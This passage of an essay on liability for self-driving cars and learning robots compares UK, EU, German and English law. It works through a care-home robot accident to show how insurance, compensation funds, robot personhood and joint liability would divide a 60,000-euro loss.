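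Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash, could not have relied on this rule, because it protects only people using an authorised feature, and her test car needed constant monitoring.

The Act also creates new offences. A user-in-charge commits one by letting a car drive itself when a competent and careful user would find it obvious that the car was in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Act gives no guidance on whether a learned habit is part of a car's "state". If a car had swerved towards cyclists all week, a prosecutor could argue that its owner should have stopped using the self-driving feature.

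Much of this is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from late July, describes passenger service permits as among the first major parts of the Act to take effect. *UK Automated Vehicles Act* (Carrilho, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for full implementation.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| German law on driverless vehicles | Since 2021 |
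| British insurer pays first | Since 21 April 2021 |
| British permits for automated passenger services | Since 15 May 2026, apart from a few provisions |
| British limits on marketing terms such as "self-driving" | From 7 January 2027 |
| British self-driving entity and protection for the user-in-charge | Awaiting further steps; target 2027 |

London's first paid robotaxi rides began on 3 September 2026 with a driver in every car. The city licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible even while the software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At the time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process. As of October, no fully driverless passenger service had started anywhere in Europe (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026, *Who's driving the future of autonomous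 transport in London?*).

### Wider proposals

Lawmakers could extend this approach to robots in care homes, shops and private houses. The EU directive allows this because it does not affect national liability rules based on something other than a defect. The main proposals differ in who pays and what they encourage that person to do.

| Proposal | Who pays the victim | What it encourages | What it fails to cover |
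|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | The organisation that runs the machine | Choosing safe machines, limiting where they run, acting on complaints | Damage that an uninsured operator can't afford |
| Employer-style liability | The organisation whose work the machine does | Supervising the machine as closely as a new employee | Harm from behaviour that would be acceptable in a person |
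| Animal-keeper liability | The machine's keeper | Withdrawing a machine that starts to behave oddly | Most business use, if the law copies the German exception |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Whatever the insurer rewards with lower premiums | Losses that the policy excludes or that exceed its limit |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who contributes to the fund | Little, unless riskier contributors pay more | Injuries outside the fund's rules |
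| Legal personhood for robots | The robot, from money set aside for it | Little, unless the owner also loses money | Damage that exceeds the robot's assets |

### Making the operator pay

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Its proposal covered both the organisation that runs the system and any "backend operator" that continues to supply data and support. The European Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it later withdrew.

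One objection is that an operator may have little control over what its machine learns. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The hospital can choose the robot and decide which operations it performs, but it can't retrain the model. A hospital that has to pay for every mistake might also refuse to use a robot that makes fewer mistakes than its surgeons.

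Supporters can reply that the hospital benefits from the robot, is easy for a patient to find and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This reply works only if recovery is practical, and German motor insurers have often found that it isn't. Including the backend operator is the best part of the 2020 proposal, because a manufacturer that keeps training a fleet would then be strictly liable too.

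### Treating the robot as an employee or an animal

Under English law, an employer has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone while working, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. If the same rule applied to robots, the care home would be liable when its robot injured someone by doing something that would count as careless in a human porter.

A robot can't be careless, so courts would need a different standard. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission suggested comparing the machine with a human doing the same job and, once machines are better than humans, with other machines on the market. The comparison with a human may not help the visitor much. Porters often pass people at 0.3 m without anyone calling them careless, although a good porter would slow down for someone unsteady on her feet.

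German law is also a poor model for this rule, because employers there can escape liability by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully. Under that model, the care home would be liable only if it had been careless, which is already the law.

The comparison with animals is attractive because a dog also learns from its surroundings, and we don't expect its breeder to pay for harm caused by what it learned in its new home. In Germany, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable if it injures someone. But keepers of domestic animals that serve their work, such as farm dogs, can avoid liability by proving that they took proper care, and the care home's robot is much more like a farm dog than a pet.

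English law is more helpful in one respect, because the keeper of an animal from a non-dangerous species may be strictly liable if they know it has an unusual characteristic. A similar rule for robots would make the care home liable from the day a nurse reported the close passes.

The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can update its whole fleet at once, while a breeder can't change a thousand dogs overnight. Defenders of the keeper rule would answer that it only decides who pays first, and that the keeper could still claim from the manufacturer.

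### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available, whichever liability rule applies. Critics object that people take less care when an insurer pays. Insurers can limit this by charging riskier customers more, or by insisting that manufacturers test each update and archive every version. But they need accident records to set fair premiums, and few exist for new kinds of robots.

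Fleet learning creates another problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance per year of causing a 60,000-euro accident. The insurer can expect ten accidents a year, costing 600,000 euros in total, so it must charge 600 euros per robot plus its own costs. If the accidents are independent, there will very rarely be more than 20 in a year.

Suppose instead that the risk comes from updates, and that each year there is a 1% chance of one so bad that every robot injures someone. The average cost is still 600,000 euros a year, but the bad year would cost 60 million, or 100 years of premiums. The insurer could reduce this risk by requiring that each update go to only 50 robots first. If the problem appeared in those 50, the loss would be 3 million.

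A compensation fund can help people whom insurance doesn't protect. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates victims of uninsured drivers. New Zealand goes much further. Its public scheme covers accidental injuries no matter who caused them, and largely prevents victims from suing for compensation.

Article 8(5) of the European Union's product liability directive allows but does not require member states to use or create compensation schemes for two groups of victims. The first is people injured by a defective product when nobody can be held liable under the directive, for example because nobody could have discovered the defect. The second is people who can't get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. The schemes should preferably not use public money. They would not help someone injured by a robot that was as safe as people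 could expect.

A fund makes careful manufacturers pay for damage that careless ones cause. It can reduce this unfairness by charging more to companies with worse records and by suing anyone who is liable and able to pay. I expect a fund to work best as a backup to liability, because a manufacturer that pays the same levy whatever its robots do has little reason to improve them.

### Making the robot itself liable

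In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In the same resolution, the Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts objected to electronic persons in a 2018 open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament itself opposed giving AI systems legal personality.

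A robot doesn't have to be conscious to be a legal person, since companies are legal persons and aren't conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up to solve practical problems. Its best example is maritime law, which lets someone sue a ship directly. If the owners fail to appear, a court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. The paper argues that a similar rule could work for a software agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died.

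A ship is valuable and its owner may be on another continent behind several shell companies, whereas the care home's robot may be worth only 20,000 euros and its owner is in the building. If the visitor could claim only from the robot, she would lose at least 40,000 of her 60,000 euros, while the manufacturer that failed to limit the robot's learning would pay nothing. Supporters of personhood could answer that the law should require each robot to have enough capital or insurance, but then the insurance would protect the victim, and the law can require insurance without making the robot a person. Personhood might still be useful for machines that have no owner.

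### When several parties are liable

Under any of these proposals, the loss still has to be divided when several parties contributed to an accident. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can demand the full sum from any liable party but can't collect it twice. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares through recourse.

If several companies are liable under the EU directive, such as a robot's manufacturer and the supplier of its control model, Article 12 makes them jointly liable. Article 14 lets the company that pays seek reimbursement from the others under national law. The German Civil Code also makes an operator, such as a care home, jointly liable with these companies if its own carelessness contributed to the injury.

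If one of the companies responsible for an injury can't pay its share, joint liability places that loss on the other companies that helped cause the injury, which seems fairer than leaving it with the injured person. This can be harsh, since critics point out that a company responsible for a quarter of the damage may have to pay for all of it simply because it still has money. Florida has generally chosen the opposite rule, as in the *Benavides* case.

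Companies can use contracts to shift the loss among themselves. For example, a manufacturer could sell its robots on condition that customers reimburse it for accidents caused by learned behaviour. Under Article 15, such a clause cannot reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured person. It could still make a customer, such as a care home, pay for the accident, although German courts can strike down standard terms that treat the other business unreasonably. The clause would also be bad for safety, because the manufacturer would no longer pay for accidents caused by dangers that only it could remove.

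A special rule protects small software companies. A manufacturer has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if both of these conditions are met:

- the software maker was a small company or microenterprise when it put the component on the market, which means fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than 10 million euros, counted together with any partner or linked companies;
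- the manufacturer agreed in the contract to give up its right of recourse.

A start-up therefore still has to negotiate for its protection, and a large manufacturer can refuse. Even with an agreement, the injured person can sue the start-up directly for the full sum, so to be safe, the start-up also needs the manufacturer to promise to reimburse it. It is unclear how the rule applies to a supplier that grows while it keeps releasing new versions of its model, because each version might count as a new component.

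### Dividing the 60,000 euros

Suppose a court finds all three parties in the care home case liable. The manufacturer sold the robot without a limit on what it could learn, the supplier's model did not keep the distance the manufacturer had asked for, and the care home ignored a nurse's complaint. The court sets the manufacturer's share at 50%, or 30,000 euros, and the supplier's and care home's shares at 25% each, or 15,000 euros. If everyone can pay, the visitor receives her 60,000 euros under either system.

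The difference appears if the supplier is insolvent and uninsured. If each party owes only its own share, the visitor receives 45,000 euros and bears the remaining 15,000 herself. Under joint liability, she can collect the full 60,000 from the manufacturer, which can then seek part of it from the care home.

German law spreads an insolvent party's share among the others. If they divide it in proportion to their own shares, two to one here, the manufacturer bears 10,000 euros of the shortfall and the care home 5,000.

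| Situation | Visitor receives | Manufacturer bears | Supplier bears | Care home bears | Visitor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €60,000 | €30,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 | €0 |
| Supplier insolvent, each pays its own share | €45,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Supplier insolvent, joint liability | €60,000 | €40,000 | €0 | €20,000 | €0 |
| Supplier small but solvent, manufacturer has paid and given up recourse | €60,000 | €45,000 | €0 | €15,000 | €0 |

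The care home could reasonably object to paying the extra 5,000 euros. The manufacturer chose the supplier and could have checked its finances or required it to have insurance, while the home may not have known who built the model. A German court might accept this argument and treat the manufacturer and its supplier as one unit. The manufacturer would then bear the whole shortfall and pay 45,000 euros in total.

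If the care home had not been careless, it would owe nothing. The manufacturer and the supplier would divide the 60,000-euro loss, and the manufacturer would have to pay all of it if the supplier was insolvent. If both were insolvent and uninsured, the visitor could get money only from a compensation fund, if her country had set one up.

### Behaviour learned from many users

Dividing the loss this way depends on a court being able to tell who contributed what. Suppose instead that the 0.3 m distance came from a fleet update trained on runs in 400 care homes, where the shared model had learned to pass more closely because people usually stepped aside.

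If the homes contributed equally and their effects added up, each one's data shortened the distance by half a millimetre. Leaving out any one home's data would almost certainly not have prevented the accident, so under the usual test of causation no single home caused it, although together they did. In real training, the effect of one home's data also depends on the data from all the others. Engineers could estimate each home's influence by retraining the model many times with different homes left out, but this would be expensive and wouldn't show that any household had done something wrong.

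The European Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. This makes sense for a technician who teaches a single robot, but it works badly for a fleet, where the trainers may include thousands of employees who only freed a stuck robot and residents who stepped out of its way.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug her mother took during pregnancy. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to claim from several manufacturers according to their market shares. A court could similarly divide the loss among customers according to how much data they supplied. But the drug companies had all sold the product that allegedly caused the harm, whereas most of the care homes had only used their robots normally. Dividing the loss this way would also be impractical,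 because if the 400 homes shared 15,000 euros equally, each would owe 37.50 euros, less than the cost of collecting it.

The 2019 expert group proposed a better rule for companies that jointly supply parts of one system. If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but can't show which part, all the companies should be jointly liable. This would help the visitor if nobody could tell whether the manufacturer's scoring or the supplier's model had produced the shorter distance, but it would not make the other customers liable.

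The manufacturer should bear any share of the loss that nobody can trace, because it decides which data to collect, how to score the runs and whether to release the new version. This could mean paying for its customers' bad habits, but it can test for these before releasing an update, and it could still claim from a customer who had deliberately taught the robots something dangerous. It can also spread the cost through its prices. If the fleet had one robot in each of the 400 homes and caused one such accident a year, covering the full 60,000 euros would cost 150 euros per robot a year.
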